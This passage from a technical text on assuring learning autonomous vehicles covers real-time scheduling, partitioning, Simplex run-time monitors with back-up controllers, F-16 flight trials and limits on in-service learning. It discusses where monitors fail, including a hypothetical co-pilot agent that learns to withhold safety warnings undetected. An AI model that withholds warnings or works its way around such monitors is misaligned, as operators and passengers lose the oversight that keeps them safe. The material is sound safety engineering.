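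$$(P_A + 10) + (P_B + 100) < 500, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_A + P_B < 390.$$

The Scheduler has to reject intervals set in proportion to the length of each reaction, which would divide the 390 milliseconds into about 35 for A and 354 for B. The real-time subsystem cannot interrupt a reaction once it has started, so A will miss its turn while B runs for 100 milliseconds.

The planner can avoid the problem by first giving each reaction 100 milliseconds, the length of the longer one, and then dividing the remaining 190 in proportion. This makes the intervals about 117 and 272 milliseconds. Running A and B alternately takes 110 milliseconds per cycle, which satisfies both intervals. In the worst case A finishes after 120 milliseconds and B 210 milliseconds later, for a total of 330, within the 500-millisecond deadline.

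Now suppose the same danger could cause failure after only 300 milliseconds. The two intervals must then add up to less than 190 milliseconds. But A and B have to take turns, so neither interval can be shorter than 110 milliseconds and their sum is at least 220. No choice of intervals will work, so the Scheduler must reject the plan. The developer would need faster reactions, a second processor or an easier task.

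This early refusal is CIRCA's main advantage over a system that reacts as fast as it can. Such a system might pass nearly every test at 300 milliseconds, because reactions usually take less than their worst-case time, and nobody would know that it could fail. The drawback is that a processor scheduled for the worst case is often idle, although CIRCA can use some of that time for reactions it does not guarantee.

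A Soar agent could in principle serve as the AI subsystem. Slow rule matching or a growing memory would then delay the next plan but not the reactions already running. An assessor would still need evidence about the model, the Scheduler and the real-time subsystem, but not a worst-case execution time for the agent.

### Sharing one computer safely

Separate processors add weight and use power, both of which are limited on a small vehicle. The usual alternative is partitioning, in which the operating system gives each program a fixed area of memory and fixed periods of processor time. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics software, specifies this kind of partitioning.

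Suppose a processor repeats a 50-millisecond cycle, with 10 milliseconds for flight control and 40 for a reasoner. The operating system suspends the reasoner after its 40 milliseconds and resumes it in the next cycle. A rule match that needs 400 milliseconds of computing would take ten cycles, or half a second, and flight control would run on time in every cycle. Memory is divided too, so an agent that records episodes for a month can fill only its own area.

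Programs on a chip with several processor cores can slow each other down even when each has its own core. The cores often share a cache (a small, fast memory) and a connection to the main memory, so a neural network on one core can delay a control program on another. To limit this, designers can divide the cache between programs and reserve a share of the memory traffic for each.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) combined these measures using a hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart. They assumed the neural network was untrustworthy and put it in one partition with Linux. The other partition held the safety functions and had sole control of the motors. The hypervisor enforces this separation regardless of what the network has learned or does.

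The first test used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright, with a control period of 4 milliseconds. The safety partition sent the rod's position to the network and waited for a command. Over 10,000 samples, each exchange took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the period ended.

These measurements do not prove an upper limit. By the arithmetic used earlier for failure-free flying hours, 10,000 independent samples without an overrun show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 exchanges overrun. At 250 exchanges a second, that could still mean an overrun every 13 seconds. The design can tolerate a late command because the safety partition checks whether a fresh one has arrived and can switch to its own simple controller if not. The safety functions took only a few microseconds per step.

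The second test used a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor with a laser scanner and a camera. Sending a 64-byte message from one partition to the other and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials. The full control step met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 samples. These results are limited evidence about timing because the rover's safety partition ran a stripped-down version of Ubuntu Linux, whereas the pendulum's had used a real-time operating system.

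Isolation also made the rover harder to build. Each port and sensor had to belong to one partition, and the safety functions needed two of the four processor cores. Nesti and colleagues also report occasional unexpected behaviour from ROS 2, the robotics software that ran in both partitions. Three of the researchers have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent trial would be useful.

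### Making concurrent programs repeatable

Partitioning controls how much time each program gets, but not the order in which programs exchange messages. The car industry has encountered this problem in Adaptive AUTOSAR, a software standard from the AUTOSAR consortium. According to AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Adaptive Platform Design* (2024), the consortium created it because automated driving needs more computing power and processor cores than its older Classic standard was built for.

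*Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) traced the variation to three causes. Threads inside a program can run in any order, a program may handle messages from different senders in any order, and the network may deliver those messages after an unpredictable delay. In the paper's simplest example, a few lines of code that look certain to print 3 could print any of four values.

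They then examined the consortium's demonstration of a brake assistant, which is a chain of five programs. The first two supply camera images, the third finds the lane, the fourth detects vehicles in it and the last decides whether to brake. Each of the later programs runs every 50 milliseconds and reads a one-item input buffer. If a new image arrives before the program has read the previous one, the older image is lost. The fourth program can also combine one image with the lane position from another.

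Across 20 runs, such errors affected between 0.018% and 22.25% of frames, averaging 5.60%. The rate seemed to depend mainly on exactly when the programs started. A tester who saw only the best run would have found about one error in 5,500 frames, with no sign that the same software might mishandle more than one frame in five on another run.

Their remedy uses software components called reactors, which attach a time tag to every message and process messages in the order of their tags. A receiver must not act on a message while an earlier one could still be on its way. If a message starts with tag $t$, the receiver therefore waits until

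$$t + D_s + L + E,$$

where $D_s$ is the time allowed for the sender to finish, $L$ is the longest network delay and $E$ is the largest difference between the two computers' clocks.

For the brake assistant, Menard and colleagues allowed 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds for the last four programs and 5 milliseconds for each message between them. All four ran on one computer, so $E$ was zero. The brake command is therefore issued within $60 + 3 \times 5 = 75$ milliseconds of the image's arrival, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.5 metres. The reactor version ran without the earlier errors, but each stage has to wait out the worst-case time even when the data are ready sooner.

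Correct operation depends on the time limits, which were estimates. If a program overruns its limit, the system reports an error, whereas the original would have silently used the wrong image. This is an improvement because engineers can see the fault and plan a response to it.

A reasoner with no known limit on its response time cannot join such a chain as an ordinary component. But reactors can accept an untagged message and tag it with its time of arrival, as they would a sensor reading. The reasoner's advice could enter the control software this way. Engineers who recorded the advice and its tags could replay exactly what the control software did, although they could not predict when the next advice would arrive.

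Another method, logical execution time, has each task read its inputs at the start of a fixed period and release its outputs at the end, even if it finishes early. Bellassai, Sciangula and colleagues applied a version for networked computers to the same brake assistant in *Modeling the SL-LET paradigm in AUTOSAR Adaptive*. They distinguish data-flow determinism, in which a program always reads the result of the same earlier run, from time determinism, in which it also does so at a predictable time. Data-flow determinism is enough to repeat a test, but a brake assistant also needs time determinism because it has to act on time. Time-stamping messages gave them only data-flow determinism. To get both, they needed special high-priority tasks to move the data.

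The AUTOSAR standard once included a "deterministic client", which made a single program's behaviour repeatable but not that of a group of communicating programs. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Execution Management* (2023) marked the requirements for deterministic execution as obsolete. According to the change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Timing Extensions for Adaptive Platform* (2025), the consortium added logical execution time for networked systems to its timing model in 2022. However, Bellassai and colleagues found that the standard described only the periodic timing and lacked the logic to enforce it, so developers who want repeatable behaviour have to add it themselves. The reactor researchers have since built their method into a programming language, Lingua Franca, which Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues describe in *Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines*.

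### Where the timing guarantee stops

A schedule ensures that reactions run on time, but not that they are safe. The drone in the earlier example, which had learned to prefer descending but not to check for high ground, could meet every deadline while descending towards the hill. Similarly, a hypervisor can isolate a faulty network so that it cannot overwrite the safety software's memory, but a dangerous command in the correct format will still pass through the channel between them. A component on the receiving side must therefore check that the command is safe before it reaches the motors.

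The world can also change between a test and the action that follows. Musliner and colleagues describe a system that checks the door sensors of an empty building and then detonates explosives to demolish it. Somebody could walk in just after the check. Placing the sensors several metres from the building solves this, because a clear reading then means that nobody can reach the door for the next few seconds. Each test in a plan needs a similar margin, which a faster processor can reduce but not eliminate.

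CIRCA's planner can take unlimited time only if the current plan can keep the system safe for just as long. A mobile robot can usually stop and wait. The robot arm can put unfamiliar parts on the table and stop the conveyor when the table is full. An aircraft has to keep flying, so if it has enough fuel to circle safely for 20 minutes while the planner works, the planner has a 20-minute deadline. The designers then need either a limit on planning time or a prepared plan for landing without the planner's help.

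The guarantee also covers only events in the model. If the model omits a possible event, the system may lack a necessary reaction, whereas including impossible events only wastes effort. Musliner and colleagues accept this but argue that an imperfect model is no reason to give up guarantees about the situations it does cover. That is a fair defence of scheduling, but it does not show how well the model matches the world, which is what an assessor most needs to know about a vehicle that operates in unfamiliar places.

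Learning in service makes this harder if the agent can revise the model. Suppose that, after a run of easy trips, the agent concludes that the danger in the scheduling example takes at least 500 milliseconds to cause failure, when the true minimum is 300. The Scheduler will correctly accept the cycle of A and B, and the real-time subsystem will run it as planned, but in the worst case the reactions will finish 30 milliseconds too late.

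## Run-time monitors and back-up controllers

If an agent's command fails a safety check, something else has to control the vehicle. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides both the check and a back-up controller. The main controller, which may be an unverified learning agent, normally drives the vehicle. A run-time monitor tracks the vehicle's behaviour and switches control to the back-up, which is simple and verified, before the vehicle reaches a state from which the back-up could not keep it safe. Engineers call designs of this kind run-time assurance.

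In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a developer has a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. The fast program may reorder the list but cannot add, delete or change items. When it finishes, a short verified routine checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if time has run out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct regardless of what does the first sort, even if it is a person.

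Vehicles are harder because there is often no way to check that a steering command is the correct one. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command only if it might lead to instability. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

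A monitor with a back-up controller is attractive for a learning agent because the safety argument covers any command the agent might send. A new chunk in Soar can invalidate a proof about the agent's rules, but it doesn't affect a proof about the monitor and the back-up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes.

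### Safe and recoverable states

Let $x$ be the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The safe set $S$ contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. Engineers usually write it as

$$S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\},$$

where $h$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Being in $S$ is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it.

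The recoverable set $R$ contains the states from which the back-up can keep the vehicle in $S$ from then on. If $\varphi_b(t;x)$ is the state that the vehicle reaches after the back-up has controlled it for time $t$, starting from $x$, then

$$R = \{x : \varphi_b(t;x) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

(Hobbs and colleagues call $S$ the constraint set and $R$ the safe set.)

The monitor must act before the vehicle leaves $R$, and no switch is instantaneous. Let $\tau$ be the longest time from one check until a switch ordered at the next check takes effect. The main controller may keep control only if

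$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R,$$

where $\text{Reach}_\tau(x)$ is every state the vehicle could get to within $\tau$, whatever the main controller commands.

The vehicle must pass a check before the main controller first takes over. Passing means that the vehicle will still be in $R$ when a switch ordered at the next check could take effect. If it passes the next check, the same reasoning applies. If it fails, the back-up takes over inside $R$ and keeps the vehicle in $S$.

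This argument applies however the main controller works, but it requires the monitor to measure the state correctly and switch in time, the back-up to do what its designers proved, and the vehicle model to be accurate enough to calculate $R$ and the reachable states. Sha adds that faults in the main controller must not corrupt or delay the safety components. The partitions described in the previous section are one way to prevent this, and Nesti and colleagues built theirs for a Simplex design.

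Calculating $R$ is often the hardest part. Engineers can work out a region before the vehicle enters service, for example with a barrier certificate, a function that proves the vehicle cannot cross the region's boundary while the back-up controller is in control. Yang, Islam and colleagues use this method to derive the switching rule in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The method becomes difficult when the state has many variables, and the resulting region may be much smaller than the true one.

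The alternative is to simulate the back-up during operation. At each check, the computer simulates a limited time ahead and confirms that the vehicle would stay in $S$ and finish in a state it can safely remain in, such as parked or flying in a circle clear of obstacles. This is easier to calculate for a complicated vehicle. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise, and that a simulation checks only separate moments, so the vehicle could break a limit between two of them.

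### A stopping example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at $v = 10$ m/s. A switch takes $\tau = 0.5$ seconds, including the wait for the next check. During that time the main controller can accelerate at up to $a = 1$ m/s². The back-up then brakes at $b = 2$ m/s². The distance needed is

$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b} = 5 + 0.125 + \frac{10.5^2}{4} \approx 32.7 \text{ metres}.$$

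The monitor must therefore trigger the switch at least 32.7 metres before the obstacle. Braking from 10 m/s takes 25 metres of that, and the delay accounts for the rest, nearly a quarter of the total.

A small error in an assumption can cause a collision. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while the monitor still triggers the switch at 32.7 metres.

| What is actually true | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
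|---|---:|---:|
| All assumptions are correct | 32.7 m | 0 m/s |
| The main controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² | 35.5 m | 3.3 m/s |
| The vehicle is travelling at 10.5 m/s | 35.6 m | 3.4 m/s |
| The switch takes 1 second | 40.8 m | 5.7 m/s |
| The road is wet and braking is 1.5 m/s² | 41.9 m | 5.2 m/s |

The limit on acceleration matters most for a learning agent. If 1 m/s² is only the highest acceleration seen in testing, the agent could learn to accelerate harder, and the calculation would be wrong. The safety argument is independent of what the agent learns only if the motor or verified software enforces the limit.

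### Taking over or altering a command

In the basic Simplex design, the back-up takes over completely. Some systems return control as soon as the vehicle is safe again. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call latched, wait for a stated condition, such as a human releasing the brake. A command filter intervenes less, passing safe commands through unchanged and replacing an unsafe one with the closest safe command.

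Guardrails is a filter that blends the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate the smallest safety margin $m$ that the back-up would leave if it took over now. The command sent to the vehicle is

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{back-up}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,m)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how early the back-up begins to have an effect. With a large margin, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the main controller has its way. With no margin, $\lambda$ is one and the back-up has full control.

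Suppose the vehicle from the stopping example is still travelling at 10 m/s and $\beta$ is 0.1 per metre. At 52.7 metres from the obstacle, the back-up would stop it 20 metres short, so $\lambda$ is 0.14. If the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the vehicle accelerates at 0.59 m/s². At 37.7 metres the margin is 5 metres, and the vehicle brakes at 0.82 m/s² under the same command.

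A filter lets the vehicle continue its task, and people are less likely to notice an abrupt change. But it also lets the vehicle operate close to its limits for long periods, where there is the least room to recover if the model is wrong. Singletary and colleagues prove that their blended commands keep the vehicle in the recoverable set, but only for a mathematical model in which the filter acts continuously. A real filter that checks at intervals needs an extra margin, as in the stopping example.

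Either method complicates learning, because the agent observes the results of commands it did not choose, and its designers must decide whether to let it learn from those results.

### Trials on fighter aircraft

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in autumn 2014. The system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

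The main controller here was a human who had stopped responding, which is as severe a failure as most software could produce. But one successful rescue is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The hazard also suits the design, since the ground does not move and climbing is nearly always the right response.

Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 AI test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military's advanced research agency, reported no major problems but said some results differed from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base later reported that a series of 21 test flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

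The dogfights are evidence that engineers can test non-deterministic AI agents safely with people on board. The base presented them as proof that such AI can be safe in aerospace, but they are weaker evidence for that, because human pilots stayed in the cockpit to take over if necessary. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in a little over a second, leaving a pilot very little time to react.

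The flights also tested a series of agents. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, changing more than 100,000 lines of software in total. Because people made these changes on the ground, the flights did not test learning in the air.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot as the main controller. The filter passed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The back-up manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which took the aircraft away from a forbidden area without breaking the altitude limits.

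In another test, the filter had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load went past these limits by a small fraction of one g. In the mathematical model, limiting the command is enough to prevent this, but the real aircraft did not respond exactly as modelled. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The limits in the software should therefore be stricter than the limits the aircraft must stay within.

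Fourteen passes are encouraging but too few to establish high reliability. A filter that failed one test in ten would still have a 23% chance of passing all 14.

These trials did not combine a learned agent with an automatic filter in real flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation that did combine them, with a neural network flying a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft and a filter to steer it clear. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a network would join another aircraft in formation, within limits set by a similar safety system. Engineers would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, which is impossible for the unfamiliar situations in which a cognitive architecture would be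 most useful.

### A delivery van

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor built for an automated parcel van. The monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that must stay clear, and triggers an emergency stop if the laser scanners detect an obstacle there. It also stops the van if a camera image is too blurred. A human, usually at a remote control centre, must release the brake.

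The remote driver can also select a limited mode with a lower speed and a smaller zone, for example to pass through a narrow street. A smaller zone can be enough because the vehicle needs less distance to stop at a lower speed. At 5 m/s, with the other figures unchanged, the stopping formula gives 10.2 metres instead of 32.7.

The researchers tested the system on a model car and then on a full-size vehicle driving towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. The vehicle stopped at least one metre short. They had adjusted the zone and the obstacle detector to achieve this, so the result shows that suitable settings exist for those tests, but not that they would work elsewhere. They had not yet quantitatively evaluated the system with moving obstacles.

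The eight laser scanners also produced "ghost" points where there was no object. Aniculaesei and colleagues filtered out this noise, and the vehicle could then drive several laps without stopping unnecessarily. A filter strong enough to remove ghost points may also remove a small real obstacle, so an assessor would need to test for both unnecessary stops and missed obstacles.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

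The standards organisation ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) turns the design into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and this one in 2021. The 2021 edition calls the unverified controller the complex function and the back-up a recovery function. It also requires an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and back-up use them, and a switch that always selects exactly one source of commands.

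Developers must set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner limit, the trigger threshold, at which the recovery function takes over. The aircraft may then return to normal operation or stay safely between the two limits with the recovery function in control. If it crosses the outer limit, the safety system has failed.

Developers must also calculate the system's coverage. Let $D_{R_i}$ be the set of conditions in which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble. The coverage is

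$$D = \left(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right),$$

and the system may only be in use inside $D$. The formula alone does not ensure that the monitor and the recovery function deal with the same hazard. A monitor that detects high ground is no help if the only recovery available is for avoiding other aircraft, so a developer should do the calculation separately for each hazard.

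ASTM requires developers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

The safety components need as much assurance as the main controller would have needed without them. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that if a function calls for level A, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Assuring these components takes less effort because they are simpler than the main controller.

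Even then, the quality of the main controller still matters. Suppose it needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, and the safety system fails in one rescue in a million. The expected accident rate is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

If the agent learns behaviour that makes the back-up take over every hour, the rate rises to $10^{-6}$ per hour, even though the safety system has not changed. Operators should therefore count how often the back-up takes over and treat an increase as a sign that the safety case may no longer hold. ASTM warns developers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed main controller.

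One aim of the 2021 edition of F3269 is to let developers upgrade the main controller after certification with few changes to the approval. Its appendices include an autopilot that learns in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this autopilot has an automatic recovery function, with the human pilot as a second back-up. But the appendices are only illustrations, and ASTM acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. Meeting F3269 therefore does not guarantee that an aircraft will be approved.

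### Damaged aircraft

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers Simplex attractive for improving the efficiency of an undamaged aircraft. A conventional flight controller may need as many as 30 sets of parameters for different speeds, heights and weights, each of which developers must certify. With Simplex, they could instead certify a few crude controllers that only need to be safe, and use an adaptive controller for good performance within the limits the crude controllers protect.

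Rushby doubts that Simplex helps when an aircraft is damaged, and coping with damage is one of the main reasons for wanting adaptive control. Engineers calculate the recoverable set for an intact aircraft. If part of a wing is missing, the back-up may be unable to fly the aircraft, while the adaptive controller may have learned to cope. Switching to the back-up could then cause a crash.

Disabling the monitor after serious damage would let the adaptive controller operate without it, but an automatic switch or a pilot would have to decide that the damage was serious enough. Rushby believes that developers could never certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one. Useful limits on the damage are also almost impossible to describe in advance, because a piece of a control surface, for example, might have come off cleanly or might still be flapping.

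*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) offers a partial solution. It adds a verified monitor that estimates how far the vehicle's behaviour differs from the model. Control passes to a more robust back-up if the difference becomes too large or if the vehicle is about to leave its recoverable set. The calculation of that set allows for the possible effects of damage. The paper's example is a cart that balances a rod while wheel damage increases friction.

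The method requires a known upper limit on how much the damage can change the vehicle's behaviour, and a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensors or actuators fail. These assumptions may be reasonable for a worn wheel, but they exclude a jammed rudder. Rushby's objection therefore still applies to much of the damage that people want adaptive flight control to handle.

### False alarms and shared sensors

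A monitor that switches to the back-up controller too readily can also be dangerous. An unnecessary emergency stop may cause the vehicle behind to crash into it, and people may turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks means an unnecessary intervention about every 28 hours.

Measurement errors force a compromise between switching too late and braking too early. If the distance reading in the stopping example has a standard deviation of one metre, a designer might add three metres and switch at 35.7 metres. This makes a late switch unlikely, but most of the time the vehicle will brake earlier than it needs to. A smaller margin would reduce false alarms but lead to more late or missed interventions.

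A more serious problem arises when the monitor and the main controller use the same sensor. If a laser scanner misses one obstacle in 1,000, neither component can react to that obstacle, however good its software. A separate sensor with the same miss rate would reduce the chance of both sensors missing an obstacle to one in a million, but only if their errors were independent, and heavy rain could blind both at once.

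The input manager in F3269 can catch some errors, such as a compass heading outside the range from 0 to 360 degrees or independent measurements that disagree. But a wrong value can be plausible. A GPS position that drifts slowly between tall buildings may stay within the permitted range, so the check needs another source of information, such as the air taxi's inertial unit. Similarly, the parcel van's blur check can detect leaves on the camera lens but not a sharp image that the software has misinterpreted.

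### Hazards with no simple safe action

Simplex works only if the back-up controller can bring the vehicle to a safe state. A slow van can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing. For an aircraft circling on limited fuel, a state that looks recoverable over ten minutes may not be recoverable over an hour.

The safest available action sometimes destroys the vehicle. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated areas. If an aircraft crosses its permitted boundary, the safety system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach people. This is a sensible back-up for cargo aircraft but not for an air taxi carrying passengers.

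Avoiding one hazard can also conflict with avoiding another. Pulling up to clear a hill, for example, might put an aircraft in the path of another. ASTM requires a priority order when several recovery functions are available, and a component called an arbitrator when monitors disagree. It leaves the choice to the developer, and Nagarajan and colleagues say the problem needs more research. Guardrails uses a single turn, which avoids the conflict for fixed boundaries, but another aircraft might be in the way.

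### Monitoring decisions instead of physical limits

Altitude, speed and distance are easy to compare with a limit, but a cognitive architecture also makes decisions whose quality has no simple measure, such as which landing site to choose. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu tried to make that decision checkable for a large military helicopter landing on unprepared ground. They turned a US Navy pilot's checklist into eight yes-or-no assessments of the site and the route. The agent may choose any site that passes all eight. If no site passes, it keeps looking until it has to return for fuel.

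Some assessments are precise, such as whether the site has a clear circle 75 feet across, lies below 3,000 feet and has a crosswind of less than 5 knots. Only one of the $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of answers allows a landing. An official could approve the system without being able to predict which suitable spot on an empty football field the agent would choose.

Costello and Xu described the requirements in PVS, a theorem prover, and applied them to 11 hypothetical sites. The model accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other ten, which each failed one. This was almost inevitable, because the rule is that every condition must be true. They also showed the procedure to four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots. All four considered it adequate if its assumptions held, but they had helped to write the requirements, so their review was not independent.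 Costello and Xu left simulation and flight tests for later work.

The procedure assumes that the software can already tell a tumbleweed from a tall bush, a hard judgement that pilots have to learn. The helicopter's downdraught will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the aircraft could tip it over. If the monitor must recognise bushes as well as the agent does, it is no longer a simple component that engineers can easily verify.

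Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. A monitor for high-level decisions needs a similar advantage, which it can get if the main controller supplies evidence. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe "certified control", a design by Jackson and others in which the main controller sends a certificate explaining why its proposed action is safe, and the monitor checks the certificate before allowing the action. They demonstrated the design with laser-scanner data. The monitor only has to confirm that the measurements support the proposed clear path, whatever method the main controller used to find it.

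Run-time monitors work less well when the dangerous decision is to do nothing. If the air-taxi co-pilot learns to withhold a warning about a faulty GPS receiver, it sends no command for a monitor to reject, and the aircraft may stay within every physical limit for some time. A separate alarm could always warn the pilot when the sensors disagree by more than a fixed amount, as the co-pilot's own fixed rule does in the most serious range. Below that amount, the monitor would have to decide whether this particular pilot needed the warning, which is the same decision the co-pilot is learning to make.

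## Limits on what the system may learn

A monitor can reject only the warnings that the air-taxi co-pilot sends, but designers can decide in advance which warnings the co-pilot may learn to withhold. The co-pilot learns only in the two middle ranges of sensor disagreement and always warns in the most serious range. This approach is called bounded adaptivity, meaning that the system can learn in service only within limits that engineers have analysed and an assessor has accepted.

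Bounded adaptivity avoids the need to examine every history a learning agent might have. If the learned state $\theta_t$ can never leave a set $\Theta$, it is enough to show that the system is safe for every member of $\Theta$. The same evidence then applies however long the agent has been learning.

The drawback is that the safety case has to be made for the worst member of the set. For the co-pilot, this is an agent that stays silent in both middle ranges because its pilot has dismissed every alert. The most serious range must therefore start at a disagreement small enough that silence below it is tolerable.

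### Kinds of limit

Suppose a vehicle learns how much distance to keep from obstacles. Its designers could limit the learning in five ways:

| What the limit controls | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which parameters may change | The vehicle may adjust its distance but not its braking rule | The distance may affect safety in a way nobody expected |
| How far they may change in total | The distance stays between 18 and 25 metres | Some value in that range may be unsafe |
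| How fast they may change | Each update alters the distance by at most 0.1 metres | Many small changes can add up |
| In which situations they may change | Learning stops in heavy rain, which confuses the laser scanner | The vehicle may not recognise heavy rain |
| After which check a change takes effect | A new distance must first pass 1,000 simulated encounters | The simulations may omit the encounter that matters |

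In the extreme case, the system is frozen and nothing may change. Most designs that learn in service need to combine several of these limits, because each leaves a gap that another can cover.

### How much a small change can matter

Let $g(x,\theta)$ be the command a system gives in situation $x$ when its learned parameter is $\theta$. The sensitivity $L$ is the most that the command can change per unit change in the parameter. If learning moves the parameter by at most $\delta$ from its approved value $\theta_0$, then

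$$|g(x,\theta)-g(x,\theta_0)| \le L\,|\theta-\theta_0| \le L\delta.$$

For example, a boat's controller might turn the rudder by $k$ degrees for every degree of heading error. If the heading error never exceeds 30 degrees, then $L = 30$. If learning may change $k$ by at most 0.1, it can change the rudder angle by at most 3 degrees. So if the approved controller always stays at least 5 degrees short of an angle that would make the boat heel dangerously, the learned controller will stay at least 2 degrees short.

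This bound applies to a single command in a given situation. A boat that steers differently also ends up somewhere else, where it will receive different commands. Let $e_t$ be the gap after $t$ steps between the path of the learned controller and the path of the approved one. If each altered command adds at most $c$ to the gap, and the gap already there grows or shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each step, then

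$$e_{t+1} \le \rho\, e_t + c.$$

When $\rho$ is 0.9, the vehicle tends to return to its course and the gap never exceeds $10c$. When $\rho$ is 1.1, the bound passes $1{,}100c$ after 50 steps. A small limit on learning is therefore much more useful in a vehicle that is already stable.

The bound also fails when the output is a choice between separate actions, as it is in Soar. The two survey boats described earlier started with an estimate of 0.50 for the northern route and 0.45 for the southern one. If learning may move each estimate by at most 0.02, north stays ahead, but with a limit of 0.03, north can fall to 0.47 while south rises to 0.48, and the boat switches to the southern route. In general, a choice is protected only if the gap between the best option and the next is more than $2\delta$. Engineers can look for situations with a smaller gap and check that both options are safe there.

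### Why a rate limit needs a floor

A limit on the size of each update seems cautious, but it does not limit the total. Suppose a vehicle must keep 20 metres from other traffic, and each update may reduce this distance by up to 0.1 metres. After $n$ updates the distance may be as low as

$$20 - 0.1n \text{ metres},$$

which is 10 metres after 100 updates and zero after 200. At one update an hour, the vehicle could halve its separation in little more than four days. A reviewer who compared each setting only with the one before would never see a change larger than 10 centimetres.

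A fixed floor solves this. If the distance can never fall below 18 metres, the developer has to show that 18 metres is safe, and it no longer matters how many updates the vehicle makes. The rate limit is still useful because it gives people time to notice a trend. It also helps keep the controller stable, since Nguyen points out that the faster an adaptive controller learns, the less delay it can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

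Limits that are safe for each parameter separately may be unsafe together. Suppose a vehicle normally travels at 8 m/s with a separation of 20 metres and brakes at 2 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, it needs $8^2/(2 \times 2) = 16$ metres to stop, so reducing the separation to 18 metres is safe. Raising the speed to 8.8 m/s increases the stopping distance to 19.4 metres, which is also safe if the separation stays at 20 metres. If the vehicle learns both changes, it needs 19.4 metres and has only 18. With ten adjustable parameters there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of highest and lowest values, and the worst case may lie between them.

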